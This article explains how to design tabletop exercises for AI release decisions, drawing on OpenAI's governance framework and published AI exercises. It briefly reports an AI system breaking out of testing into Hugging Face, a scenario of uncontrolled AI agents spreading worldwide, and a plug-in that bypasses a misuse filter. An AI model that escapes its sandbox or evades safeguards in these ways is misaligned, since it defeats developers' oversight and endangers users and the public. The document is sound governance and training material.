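# Using incident tabletop exercises to train AI release governance: design, learning goals and common pitfalls

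## What a tabletop exercise is and what AI release governance decides

A tabletop exercise is a discussion of a simulated incident. A facilitator describes an emergency, and participants, acting in roles, say what they would do, whom they would tell and on whose authority, without operating any real systems. Emergency managers, health agencies and IT departments have used the format for at least twenty years. It also seems to suit AI developers' decisions about whether to release a model, restrict it, withdraw it or release it again once the facts have changed. Release governance is the set of rules, people and records an organisation uses to make these decisions.

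The people who make a release decision have to connect the model's test results, what somebody approved and on what conditions, and what the system is doing in use. The question here is whether a tabletop exercise can teach them to do this.

### The exercise and its parts

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), in its *Exercise Descriptions*, distinguishes exercises in which people talk, such as tabletops, from those in which they act. In a drill, people carry out a procedure under supervision, usually to check a single function in a single organisation, as when a building practises its evacuation. A drill presupposes that the procedure exists and people know it. A full-scale exercise is much larger, with several organisations responding at once in real time and possibly sending out staff and equipment as if the emergency were real. FEMA also describes a functional exercise, which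 runs in real time at management level but usually only simulates the movement of people and equipment.

Rollback, which means replacing a released system with an earlier version, shows the difference. In a drill, the on-call engineers would switch a test copy of the service back to the previous model under time pressure. In a full-scale exercise, the monitoring team, engineers, lawyers, press office and perhaps a cloud provider would all do their parts together. In a tabletop, the participants only discuss whether to roll back, what evidence would justify it and who may order it. This doesn't test whether the switch works, so a tabletop is no substitute for the drill.

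The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes tests from exercises in its 2006 *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*. A test uses measurable criteria to check that a system or component works, while an exercise checks a plan and the people who must carry it out. AI developers often call it a "red-teaming exercise" when experts try to make a model or its safeguards fail, but this is closer to a test in NIST's terms. NIST acknowledges that usage varies between organisations and does not present its definitions as definitive.

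A session opens with a briefing on the purpose, the roles and the rules of play, led by the facilitator. Participants also receive the evidence file, which contains the documents they will work from. The scenario then describes the emergency up to the simulated present. In what FEMA calls a basic tabletop, the scenario stays fixed and participants work through a list of problems. In a more advanced one, new messages change the situation during play.

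Those messages are injects. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines them as "scripted pieces of information added to direct the flow of the exercise". An inject might be a written note, a simulated phone call or a video. Training for release decisions almost certainly needs the advanced kind of exercise, because the hard part is working out how a new fact affects an approval that people have already given. With a fixed scenario, participants would face that problem only once.

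Each inject should force a judgement or a decision. Players discuss it with the actual plans and rules in front of them and decide what to do, and the facilitator works their decision into what happens next. After play, participants examine what they decided and why in a debrief, also known as a "hotwash". NIST advises organisers to combine comments from the debrief with observers' notes from play in an after-action report. The report is useful only if it lists the changes to be made, with an owner and a deadline for each.

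It is uncertain how much tabletop exercises improve real decisions, despite the many manuals on them. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed fifteen studies, ten of which described and evaluated a single exercise. It cites earlier work in which participants gained knowledge and confidence and organisations found gaps in their plans. It found that research on performance in real emergencies was underdeveloped, with a few studies from healthcare settings or of first responders. Published AI exercises mostly cover cyber response, national crisis decisions or workplace AI use, so the case for using tabletops to train release decisions rests on inference from neighbouring fields.

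### What one developer's rules decide

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a governance document on 28 May 2026 that shows what such an exercise would have to cover. The company says the document explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still treats its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

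OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Its four categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A chatbot that misquotes a refund policy falls well outside these categories, so an exercise about such an incident would need a different set of rules.

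Before deployment, OpenAI runs a suite of evaluations and decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The scores are proxies, so a high one does not prove that the model has reached a threshold, though a low one can help rule it out. The company therefore adds red-teaming by human experts, consultations and more expensive outside evaluations before it makes an overall judgement. It also treats any single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound, since better tools or prompting may draw out more later. It has sometimes acted as if a model had crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

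The thresholds form risk tiers. For cyber offence, a Tier 1 model offers help comparable to public resources, or material assistance with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks that kept small organisations from scaling up their operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model, equipped with tools, can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits without human intervention, or can devise and execute a new kind of attack when given only a high-level goal.

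Other categories are less settled. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and has not worked out tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks may be better handled by monitoring after deployment than by evaluations beforehand. Much of the evidence about manipulation that would justify keeping a model available would therefore not exist at release.

OpenAI's decision depends on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, as well as on the tier. If that risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model without further measures. If it is acceptable, the company documents why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This is probably the most useful clause in the document for an exercise designer, who can rewrite each such condition as a release condition, a stated requirement that must hold for a system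 to be released or to stay released.

OpenAI gives examples of what could undermine a justification: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, or a serious incident. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something like this has happened with a model covered by the EU AI Act, it reassesses the risk and, as appropriate, updates the Model Report, which records the original assessment. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and may run lighter evaluations in between, for example when it releases an updated version.

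Once a model is in use, OpenAI relies on threat intelligence, automated classifiers, human review and investigations to learn whether it needs more safeguards. When something looks wrong, its AI Safety Incident Response Plan applies. The steps are:

- **Detection.** A possible incident may come to light through automated monitoring, an employee, a user's support ticket, a regulator, the press, or a review of activity on or off the platform.
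- **Triage.** Staff assess whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, decide how severe it is and notify the right internal teams.
- **Investigation and response.** Response teams establish the root cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident where necessary. Longer-term fixes follow, sometimes with a retrospective.
- **External reporting.** The company works out whether a law or a voluntary commitment obliges it to tell anyone outside, and by when.

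The incident chapter has no explicit step at which responders reopen the justification for the release. That connection appears four pages later, in the chapter on model reporting, where a serious incident is one of the grounds for an update. A response team could therefore follow the incident chapter, fix the root cause and close the case without re-examining the approval. The incident chapter also does not identify who may order a withdrawal. For deployment governance, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

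The May text still appears to be current. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, logged an edit to the framework's web page on 9 September and classed it as formatting and links. The rules around it have changed more. In August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. The company had also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An evidence file should therefore give the date and version of every rule in it, or participants may argue from different texts.

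### Three kinds of evidence, and why they come apart

Suppose a company has released a coding assistant. Its red team spent two weeks trying to get working attack code out of the chat version and failed. The team's report is evaluation evidence, meaning the results of tests on the model or its safeguards. The company approved the release on condition that a misuse filter covers every product that uses the model. The approval record is governance evidence, which documents which rule applied, who approved what, and on what conditions. A month after launch, the abuse team notices a cluster of accounts getting attack code through a partner's plug-in, where the model can also run programs. The abuse team's alert is operational evidence, which covers anything people observe while the model is in use, from user reports to logs.

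None of these documents is wrong. The red team accurately reported its tests of chat. The approver asked for a filter everywhere and had no reason to think of a plug-in that did not yet exist. The abuse team can quickly ban the accounts and close the ticket. Someone has to compare all three documents to notice that a condition of the release may have failed.

In most organisations, probably nobody does that daily. Evaluators keep the test results, a safety or legal team keeps the approvals, and monitoring and support staff see the alerts. Each group knows the weak points of its own material. For example, the evaluators might know that they never tested the model with tools, but a release manager who reads only "no successful attacks" on a summary page would not.

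This gets harder over time because the red team's findings describe one version of a model in one setting, and both can change within weeks. A six-monthly review would eventually catch the plug-in, but that is too slow if the accounts are already active. Evaluation results can also change after people have started planning around them. OpenAI first judged that Astra, then an unreleased model, might reach the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* of 1 September 2026 reports that, after gathering more evidence, the company concluded that Astra did meet that threshold, the first model to do so, and required stronger safeguards. The new test results changed both the model's classification and the conditions for releasing it.

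In the same case, two people working from different frameworks could disagree about which label applies even if they agree entirely about the model. "Critical" is a term from the Preparedness Framework. The nearest description in the Frontier Governance Framework is Tier 3, and OpenAI warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

People also collect the three kinds of evidence for different purposes. Evaluators test what a model can do, or what a safeguard can withstand, under particular conditions. Approval records let others check what the organisation permitted and why. Monitoring staff track current activity among the users and products they can see. One kind of evidence therefore shouldn't be substituted for another. A signed approval is not evidence that the filter works, and a month in which monitoring finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model lacks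 a dangerous capability, because users may not have tried to use it, or may have done so in a product the monitors cannot see.

Sometimes an incident changes the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI later wrote that the breach showed why it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment) alone. It now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. OpenAI changed its requirements after a real breach, but a tabletop exercise would let people practise reasoning from an event to a changed requirement beforehand.

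### The skill to be trained

Participants should be able to say which release condition a new fact bears on, how strongly, and who must act. In the coding-assistant case, suppose the first inject is a social media screenshot in which the plug-in appears to produce attack code. This bears on the condition that the filter covers every product. Participants who turn to the red team's report instead will probably dismiss the screenshot because the testers found nothing, and miss that the testers never examined the plug-in.

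How strongly the screenshot bears on the condition depends on how much more likely it would be if the filter had failed than if it were working. People fake screenshots and mistake harmless code for an attack, so a single image may turn up almost as readily when the filter is working and should shift opinion only a little. If the evaluators then get the same output from the plug-in themselves, the condition has very likely failed, because a working filter would hardly ever let that happen. Weak evidence can still justify an urgent check when the possible harm is large. Participants need to judge the strength of the evidence separately from the size of the possible harm, which is easy to forget under time pressure.

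The abuse team can ban accounts and the evaluators can try to reproduce the output, but a failed release condition has to go to the release authority, the person or body entitled to approve, restrict or withdraw the release. An observer should give little credit to an answer like "We should escalate this and keep monitoring", because it would fit almost any inject. A good answer would say that the screenshot may mean the filter does not cover the plug-in, although the approval requires it to, and that one unverified image is weak evidence of this. It would add that the evaluators should try to reproduce the output within the hour and that the release authority should be told now that a condition is in doubt.

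## How existing AI exercises are built

Judging by their organisers' descriptions, none of the published exercises compared here centres on a release authority who must use test results, approval records and monitoring data to decide whether a model stays available. The closest ones put players in a government responding to someone else's model. Most of the exercises still solve a problem that designers of release exercises will face, such as how to make players revisit an earlier decision.

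CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, ran two of the exercises in 2024. RAND, an American research institute, has a "Day After" format in which players hold a government's crisis meeting. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three such sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play rival governments and AI companies. The two shortest formats are *Test your scenario* (2026), a workplace exercise from Australia's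 National AI Centre, and *HAIWIRE Short Play Rules*, the quick version of a card game.

| Exercise | Players | Length | How it unfolds | What players decide | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, two exercises | Over 50 experts in June 2024; AI companies and infrastructure operators in the second | 4 hours (June) | A cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system | How to share information and respond together | A playbook for government and industry |
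| Shamir and colleagues, FlowGPT | 15–20 senior officials per session | Two turns | Criminals exploit a model, then a freely downloadable rival appears | How a national government should respond | Priorities for crisis preparation |
| Smith and colleagues, Day After AGI | 10–16 | 2 hours | Two turns, a week apart in game time | What to recommend to the US president | One after-action report on four runs |
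| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Intelligence Rising | Usually 8–12, in four teams | About 4½ hours on average | Turns in which all teams act at once | Policies and research spending | Facilitators' notes, and a client report for about a quarter of games |
| National AI Centre | 3–5, including the facilitator | 60 minutes | One workplace scenario with timed injects | Who is accountable and what to change | Up to 3 governance issues and 1–3 actions |
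| *HAIWIRE Short Play Rules* | One group | About 6–10 minutes of discussion | An incident card, then 2–4 inject cards | A response, revised after each inject | Success or failure by die roll |

The number of players and the length of an exercise limit how long each person can speak. If people spoke one at a time, without breaks, each expert at CISA's June exercise would have had less than five minutes. Each player would have between seven and a half and twelve minutes in a two-hour RAND session, and between twelve and twenty in the Australian format. A release exercise needs enough time for someone to point out, say, that the red team never tested the plug-in, and for someone else to disagree, which favours a small group. A large group, however, can bring together organisations that would have to phone each other in a real incident.

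### Cyber response

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, ran the June exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services took part, along with the FBI and the National Security Agency. They worked through how they would share information and coordinate their response to a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA did not disclose what the incident was, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes as standard practice for tabletops, so outsiders can't tell whether any participant had to consider taking an AI system offline.

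The second exercise had a narrower purpose. AI companies and infrastructure operators that use AI tested a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA had planned to publish the playbook by the end of 2024 and published it in January 2025.

This order would suit a developer whose withdrawal procedure is vague or missing. The first exercise shows where people hesitate over who has to tell whom. Someone then drafts the procedure, and a second exercise tests whether people can follow it. The first might expose a gap like the one in OpenAI's incident plan, and the second could check whether responders reopen the justification for a release even when busy with something else.

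It is unknown how much the CISA exercises improved anyone's response. Ten companies praised the June session, but CISA published their statements the next day, before any of them could have seen results. OpenAI's statement came from its head of security and Microsoft's from its chief cybersecurity advisor, which suggests that these companies saw the session as work for security teams. A release authority would probably have learned something about how an outside report reaches the company, but the exercise's stated aims did not include deciding what that report means for the model's approval.

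### National crises

RAND Europe's sessions come closer to a release decision, because the players had to deal with a model that people were already misusing. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the officials played cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer would mean admitting a governance failure and hurting a company that the state had funded. In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears, which anyone can download and run. It is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards. The government loses its earlier leverage, because pressure on FlowGPT's developer doesn't affect the rival model.

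The officials had no agreed triggers for declaring a crisis, and Shamir and colleagues report that the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had operational evidence of attacks but very little evaluation evidence they could trust, because they had no reliable way to assess the model's risks themselves and depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Their proposals included restricting access to the model. But a cabinet would not normally have the developer's approval record or know the conditions on which the developer had released the model, so it could not check the attacks against those conditions.

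The second turn would work well in a developer's own exercise. Suppose the company has just found that FlowGPT's misuse filter doesn't work, and the open-weight rival appears the same afternoon. Somebody will argue that withdrawing FlowGPT no longer protects anyone, because criminals can switch to the rival. They may be right, and that affects how much good a withdrawal would do, but the release condition has still failed and someone still has to tell the release authority.

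Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency scenario also has two turns. Players act as the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. An expert briefs the players, and the facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. At the end, the facilitator asks players to evaluate their first response.

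In the first turn, players' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for "no-regret" measures, which would be worth taking whoever was responsible. These included strengthening cyber defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have reached.

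Release decisions work the same way. In the coding-assistant case, it is worth trying to reproduce the output whether or not the screenshot is genuine. A second turn could reveal that the plug-in had bypassed the filter since launch, and participants would have to revisit their decision from an hour earlier. The facilitator would need to stop them from judging it by facts nobody had at the time.

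The Robot Insurgency story bears little resemblance to a release decision, since no developer can withdraw agents that have already spread. A second series, covered in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare scenario, resembles one even less. In its seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, a Chinese influence campaign exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players decide how the US government should respond to China.

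Both series were meant to collect ideas about national preparedness, and the choice of players reflected this. Across the four Robot Insurgency runs, current or former US government officials filled 17 of the 50 places. All 11 players in the fourth run were officials, compared with one of the 12 in the third. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so a difference between two runs could come from the players or from the revised text. This matters little when gathering suggestions, but a developer comparing two teams' performance would have to keep the scenario fixed.

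### Playing the developer

In Intelligence Rising, two teams play states and two play technology companies, and all four compete to develop what the game's designers call radically transformative AI. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others are doing. It may also keep its choices secret. The facilitator then works out all the results together, sometimes by rolling a die. The 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024 lasted almost 200 hours in total, and groups from AI companies played four of them.

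Something like a release decision comes up late in the game, when a team is about to deploy a very powerful system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players running technology firms tended to emphasise safety to governments while often giving it a low priority internally. They also found that pausing to verify safety before the most advanced stage often prevented a catastrophe in the game. However, the facilitator decides how safe an advanced system turns out to be, and facilitators did this in different ways. Players therefore practise weighing safety against competition, but probably get much less practice judging from a test report whether a system is safe.

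A release exercise could borrow the competition by having a second team play a rival developer that is about to launch. The first team would then feel some of the pressure that makes a real company reluctant to withdraw a model. Mixing professional backgrounds within teams would also help. In Intelligence Rising, players with technical backgrounds often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business tended to emphasise governance structures or markets. A developer's evaluators and its safety or legal staff are divided in much the same way.

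Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the study. They also shared lessons along the way, so their observations are not independent. They completed the documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. Players were mostly younger, educated and fairly affluent people in Europe and North America, and many already worked on AI or were training to. The claim that playing changed people's beliefs is based on what the facilitators noticed during and immediately after the games. A separate study with surveys and interviews was still to come.

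The designers also acknowledge that they deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, because they wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than expected. The faster pace turned out to be more accurate, but a player who leaves such a game believing in rapid progress may only have absorbed the designers' assumption. Designers of a release exercise would make a similar mistake if every alarm in the scenario proved real. Participants would learn to withdraw the model each time, yet they would appear well trained during the exercise.

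### Short formats

The National AI Centre, an Australian government body, wrote its exercises for organisations that use AI, and participants need no technical expertise. The three scenarios involve a customer service chatbot that starts giving misleading information, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and a grant application in which generative AI has produced inaccurate citations. An exercise lasts an hour, with ten minutes for the briefing, ten for a first discussion, thirty for injects and ten to agree on actions. Participants read the centre's guidance on AI practices beforehand but see the scenario for the first time on the day.

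In the chatbot scenario, a business that bought a chatbot from a supplier faces a small release decision. It can't change the underlying model, but it can take the chatbot off its website. Participants consider who is accountable, how they would identify and deal with harm to customers, and what controls apply to a supplier's tool. The centre doesn't want facilitators to push for a single correct outcome, so a group could spend a productive hour without deciding whether the chatbot should stay up. In a release governance exercise, someone would have to make that decision before the hour ended.

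The centre's best advice is to question vague answers. When a participant offers to "check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where to find it. The facilitator can respond to "the model passed its tests" in the same way, by asking which tests it passed, which version was tested and which tools it had access to.

The centre also advises facilitators to steer discussion away from how the AI works and back to governance, accountability and decision-making. This is sensible for a manager whose chatbot has misinformed a customer, but it would do harm if a developer copied it, because a release authority's decision may depend on technical details. A facilitator who followed the Australian guide strictly might interrupt the one evaluator who was about to mention that nobody had tested the coding assistant's plug-in.

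HAIWIRE is faster and leaves more to chance. Someone draws an incident card and reads it aloud, and the group has about two minutes to agree on a response. One card describes a lender whose algorithm offers men ten times more credit than women on a popular credit card. The incident card's colour determines whether two, three or four injects follow. After each inject, the group has about two more minutes to revise its response, then rolls a ten-sided die. The response fails on a roll of one to seven.

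Rolling a die is a reasonable way to remind players that good plans sometimes fail. But if nothing else affects the roll, a careful response fails as often as a careless one, and players get no feedback on whether they read the evidence well. If injects are drawn at random, the designer cannot arrange for the third one to contradict a condition in the approval record. Two minutes is also too short to read such a record. A card game might help at the start of a longer session, to get newcomers used to changing their minds aloud.

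Other card games are designed for security teams. SeaGL's *Learn practical skills TODAY to prepare for AI Incident Response* (2025), a workshop at a free-software conference, taught people to run an AI-themed expansion of the game Backdoors and Breaches. It is meant to help organisations protect the AI they use and their own research and development, which doesn't require players to reconsider a release.

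### What AI companies practise

AI companies hold their own exercises but publish little about them. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework included "safety drills", and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2024–25 included procedures for incidents. Both companies' requirements may have changed since then. It is also unclear what OpenAI meant by "drills", which could refer to discussions or actual rollbacks.

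In the most recent account, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack, which might cut off financial services, the internet or even power and water. They expected a public and political revolt afterwards. Their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, in the hope of shaping the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe.

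An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's description fits a tabletop exercise, but it omits how often the company holds one and whether anyone who could withdraw a model takes part.

The political planning starts too late to train a release decision, because the harm has already happened and the question is how Washington will react. The same scenario would train that decision better if play began several hours earlier, when the first reports of outages were coming in and the company didn't know whether the attackers were using its model. The release authority would then have to decide whether to restrict access before anyone could confirm the cause.

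Companies also have good reason to keep such exercises private, because publishing a realistic scenario would expose weak points in their safeguards. So their silence about release exercises is only weak evidence that they don't hold any.

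## Setting learning goals and choosing the format

An organiser must first decide what the exercise is for. It can train people to make release decisions, test whether the company's plan works, or explore a question on which the company has no settled policy. *Planning and conducting crisis management exercises for decision-making* (Grunnan and Fridheim, 2017), which draws on twelve tabletop and functional exercises with military and civilian organisations, describes purposes that partly overlap with these: stronger crisis management, better plans and new skills. Many organisers never choose a purpose. Brian Donohue, a researcher at the security company Daylight Security, told the trade site IT Brew (Hurley) that most people run a tabletop because they heard it was a good idea, and end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons, with no real measurable outcome".

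### Training, testing or exploring

One session rarely does all three well, because each purpose needs something different from the facilitator. Suppose a release manager in the coding-assistant case asks whether the partner's plug-in counts as a product that the misuse filter must cover. In a training session, the facilitator should stop and work through the approval record with her. In a test of the plan, he should keep quiet and see whether she can find the answer in the documents she would have in a real incident, since his help would hide a gap. If the company has never decided whether plug-ins count, the facilitator should get people to debate it and write down the options.

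People also behave differently when they think someone is judging them. A participant who doesn't understand a test result would learn most by saying so, but if her manager is watching and an observer is scoring, she may well pretend to understand. The direct evidence for this is thin. Chambers and colleagues cite lessons from 31 exercises that RAND researchers developed with US health departments, including that some participants could feel less comfortable making mistakes depending on whom they sat with. That finding concerns power within a group, so applying it to scoring is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The National AI Centre tells facilitators to make clear that a session is about "learning, not assessment". This will only reassure people if it's true, which means keeping their scores out of performance reviews.

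Chambers and colleagues recommend choosing one primary aim early, because the scenario, the questions, the facilitator's role and the evaluation all depend on it, but most of the exercises they reviewed had several aims. The developers of one set of exercise cards, who had tried the cards with three groups, warned that aims can conflict. Their warning reflects practitioners' judgement, not a comparison of exercises with one aim and exercises with several.

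The main reason to combine training and testing in one session is that a release authority's time is scarce. A training session will probably expose a gap or two in the plan, which the organiser should record. But the organiser shouldn't tell the board that the plan "passed" if the facilitator helped people through it. A company that wants to compare teams or show improvement from year to year needs a separate session with standardised methods and measures.

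The natural order is to explore, then train, then test, because nobody can train people to apply a rule that the company hasn't written. NIST recommends teaching people their roles before a tabletop, and notes that some organisations save money by holding the training session immediately beforehand. A release team could do the same, with an hour of teaching, a break, and then a scenario in which the facilitator gives no help. The facilitator needs to tell participants clearly when the help stops.

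### From a vague aim to an observable goal

An observable learning goal states who does what, with which documents and by when, so that two observers would independently agree on whether it happened. "Improve readiness for AI incidents" is too vague to observe, but it could be rewritten as "Within ten minutes of receiving a monitoring alert, the release manager identifies the release condition the alert applies to and the test that supported that condition."

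Such wording is harder to write than it looks. According to Hurley, Howard Foard, who directs wargaming and exercises at the technology company Booz Allen, asks every client why they want an exercise and wants the objectives to be measurable. His example for executives is to practise deciding whether to pay a ransom, and whether an incident is material, while considering financial, legal, operational and reputational risks. This is a good subject for a session, but an observer would struggle to judge whether a team had met the objective, because a team that weighed the risks carefully and one that merely mentioned all four would both appear to have done so.

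Hurley also cites a white paper from CYGNVS, an incident-response platform vendor, that recommends setting success criteria in advance, such as response time and whether people follow the proper escalation path. Response time alone is a risky criterion for release decisions, because a team can respond quickly and still withdraw the wrong model.

### Five goals for release governance

The goals below divide one skill, connecting evaluation, governance and operational evidence, into parts that an observer can see. The time limits are starting points for the organiser to adjust after a trial run.

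| Goal | Vague wording | Observable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a release condition to its supporting test | "Understand our safety approvals" | Given the approval record and test reports, each participant finds the test behind three release conditions within 15 minutes, or says that there isn't one |
| Say what a test result does not show | "Improve AI literacy" | Given a test summary, each participant names two relevant differences between what the evaluators tested and what customers now use |
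| Judge whether monitoring data contradict the approval | "Make better use of monitoring" | For each alert, the group says whether it contradicts a named condition, fits it or has no bearing on it, and gives a reason |
| Name who may act | "Clarify escalation" | Within five minutes, the group names the person who may restrict the product, that person's deputy and the document that gives them the authority |
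| State what evidence would change the decision | "Stay flexible" | Before the next inject, the release authority writes down one finding that would reverse the decision and who could obtain it |

An exercise can teach participants to trace a condition to the test behind it. In the coding-assistant case, a participant who looks for the test behind the filter condition will find only the red team's report on the chat version, so the right answer is that no test supports the condition for plug-ins. A designer should include at least one gap like this. Otherwise participants will learn to expect a test behind every condition, and will keep searching until they find something that looks close enough.

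**Participants should learn to say what a result does not show.** If a red team makes 300 attempts to get attack code and none succeeds, the model may still be unsafe, though a manager could easily read the result as proof of safety. If one attempt in a hundred would succeed, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so a true success rate of 1% is only just implausible. At that rate, users who made 10,000 similar attempts a day would succeed about 100 times. Even this calculation assumes that the attempts were independent and resembled what real users try, which is often doubtful. Participants needn't do the calculation themselves, but they should ask how many attempts the testers made and not treat a failure to get attack code as proof that the model can't produce it.

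**Judging whether monitoring data contradict the approval.** Alarming data can be consistent with an approval. If the filter blocks three times as many requests this week as last week, more people may be trying to misuse the model, but the filter is stopping at least those attempts. A single confirmed case of attack code from the plug-in is much more serious because it directly contradicts the approval condition. Participants need practice with both kinds of data, and with alerts that are irrelevant to the approval, such as complaints about slow replies.

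**Naming who may act.** Participants should name the person with the authority to act, and who takes over if that person is unreachable, such as at night or during a flight. "Escalate to leadership" is too vague. The person who can restrict one product may not be the person who can withdraw the model. If the documents don't settle who has authority, the facilitator should record that as a gap in the plan rather than a failure by the participants, and tell them whose authority to assume for the rest of the session.

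One learning goal is to state what evidence would change a decision. Suppose the release authority keeps the plug-in running after seeing the screenshot. She might write, "I will switch it off if the evaluators reproduce the output once." If the group learns from the next inject that they have, everyone can see whether she switches it off. She may have a good reason not to, but she will have to give it. Without the note, she could easily decide afterwards that the new evidence wasn't important. If she decides to withdraw the product, she should likewise write down what would justify releasing it again.

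### Matching goals to formats

The word "tabletop" covers very different activities. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed thirteen studies of exercises for ambulance crews and others who respond to disasters, and grouped them by purpose. Two rehearsed a fixed procedure, seven trained teams to make decisions in a developing scenario, and four examined coordination between organisations. The review advises designers to start from the capability they want and choose the facilitation and evaluation to suit it.

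The procedural exercises were short, and their facilitators followed a script and scored answers against a reference. In one study, 107 emergency workers applied triage rules to simulated casualties of a bus crash, in sets that took 4 to 11 minutes. Facilitators of the decision exercises were usually much more active. They released information at set times, asked questions and prompted teams that got stuck. Those exercises ranged from 25-minute sessions to a two-day course.

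Tracing a condition to its test is like triage in that the designer can work out the right answer beforehand, so it suits a short discussion in which everyone writes an answer before anyone speaks. Judging monitoring data and saying what would change a decision both need a scenario that develops, because participants must commit themselves before they learn more. Prashanth and colleagues call their grouping preliminary and did not compare how well the designs worked, so it supports matching format to purpose in general more than any particular pairing.

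The durations and planning times below are based on figures from the National AI Centre and NIST, adjusted for release decisions. They are rough, especially for the drill.

| Format | Goals it suits | Time | Group | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short discussion | Trace a condition; say what a test does not show; name who may act | 60–90 minutes | 3–5, including the facilitator, plus a technical adviser | About two weeks |
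| Multi-turn role-play | Judge monitoring data; state what would change the decision | 3–4 hours, including the debrief | 6–10, plus a facilitator, an observer and a technical adviser | One month, or three if several organisations take part |
| Rollback drill | Show that the person named can give the order and that staff can carry it out | 1–2 hours | 4–8: on-call engineers, monitoring staff and the release authority or deputy | At least a month, and longer if engineers must first build a test copy of the service |

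NIST gives a length of two to four hours for tabletops with senior staff and two to eight hours for those with operational staff. Most of the health exercises that Chambers and colleagues reviewed took at least half a day, and the shorter ones either left less time for discussion or set a narrow task under time pressure. A company that can spare its release authority for only an hour should therefore pick one or two goals and drop the developing scenario, because four turns in an hour would leave almost no time to discuss each inject.

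NIST also advises organisations to run exercises for senior and operational staff separately at first, then together. Separate sessions should make it easier for people to admit what they don't know. However, a group with only one kind of role may be unable to answer some questions, a drawback that Chambers and colleagues also report. A sensible compromise is to hold the short discussions among colleagues of similar rank and keep the mixed group for the role-play, where evaluators, approvers and monitoring staff need each other's evidence.

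The rollback drill should come last, since NIST recommends training and a tabletop before a functional exercise. NIST allows three to six months to plan a functional exercise and several hours to several days to run it. A rollback drill covers a single procedure, so it should need less time. The release authority gives the order through the channel that staff would use in a real incident, and the engineers carry it out on the test copy. An observer times each step and checks that the earlier version is answering requests.

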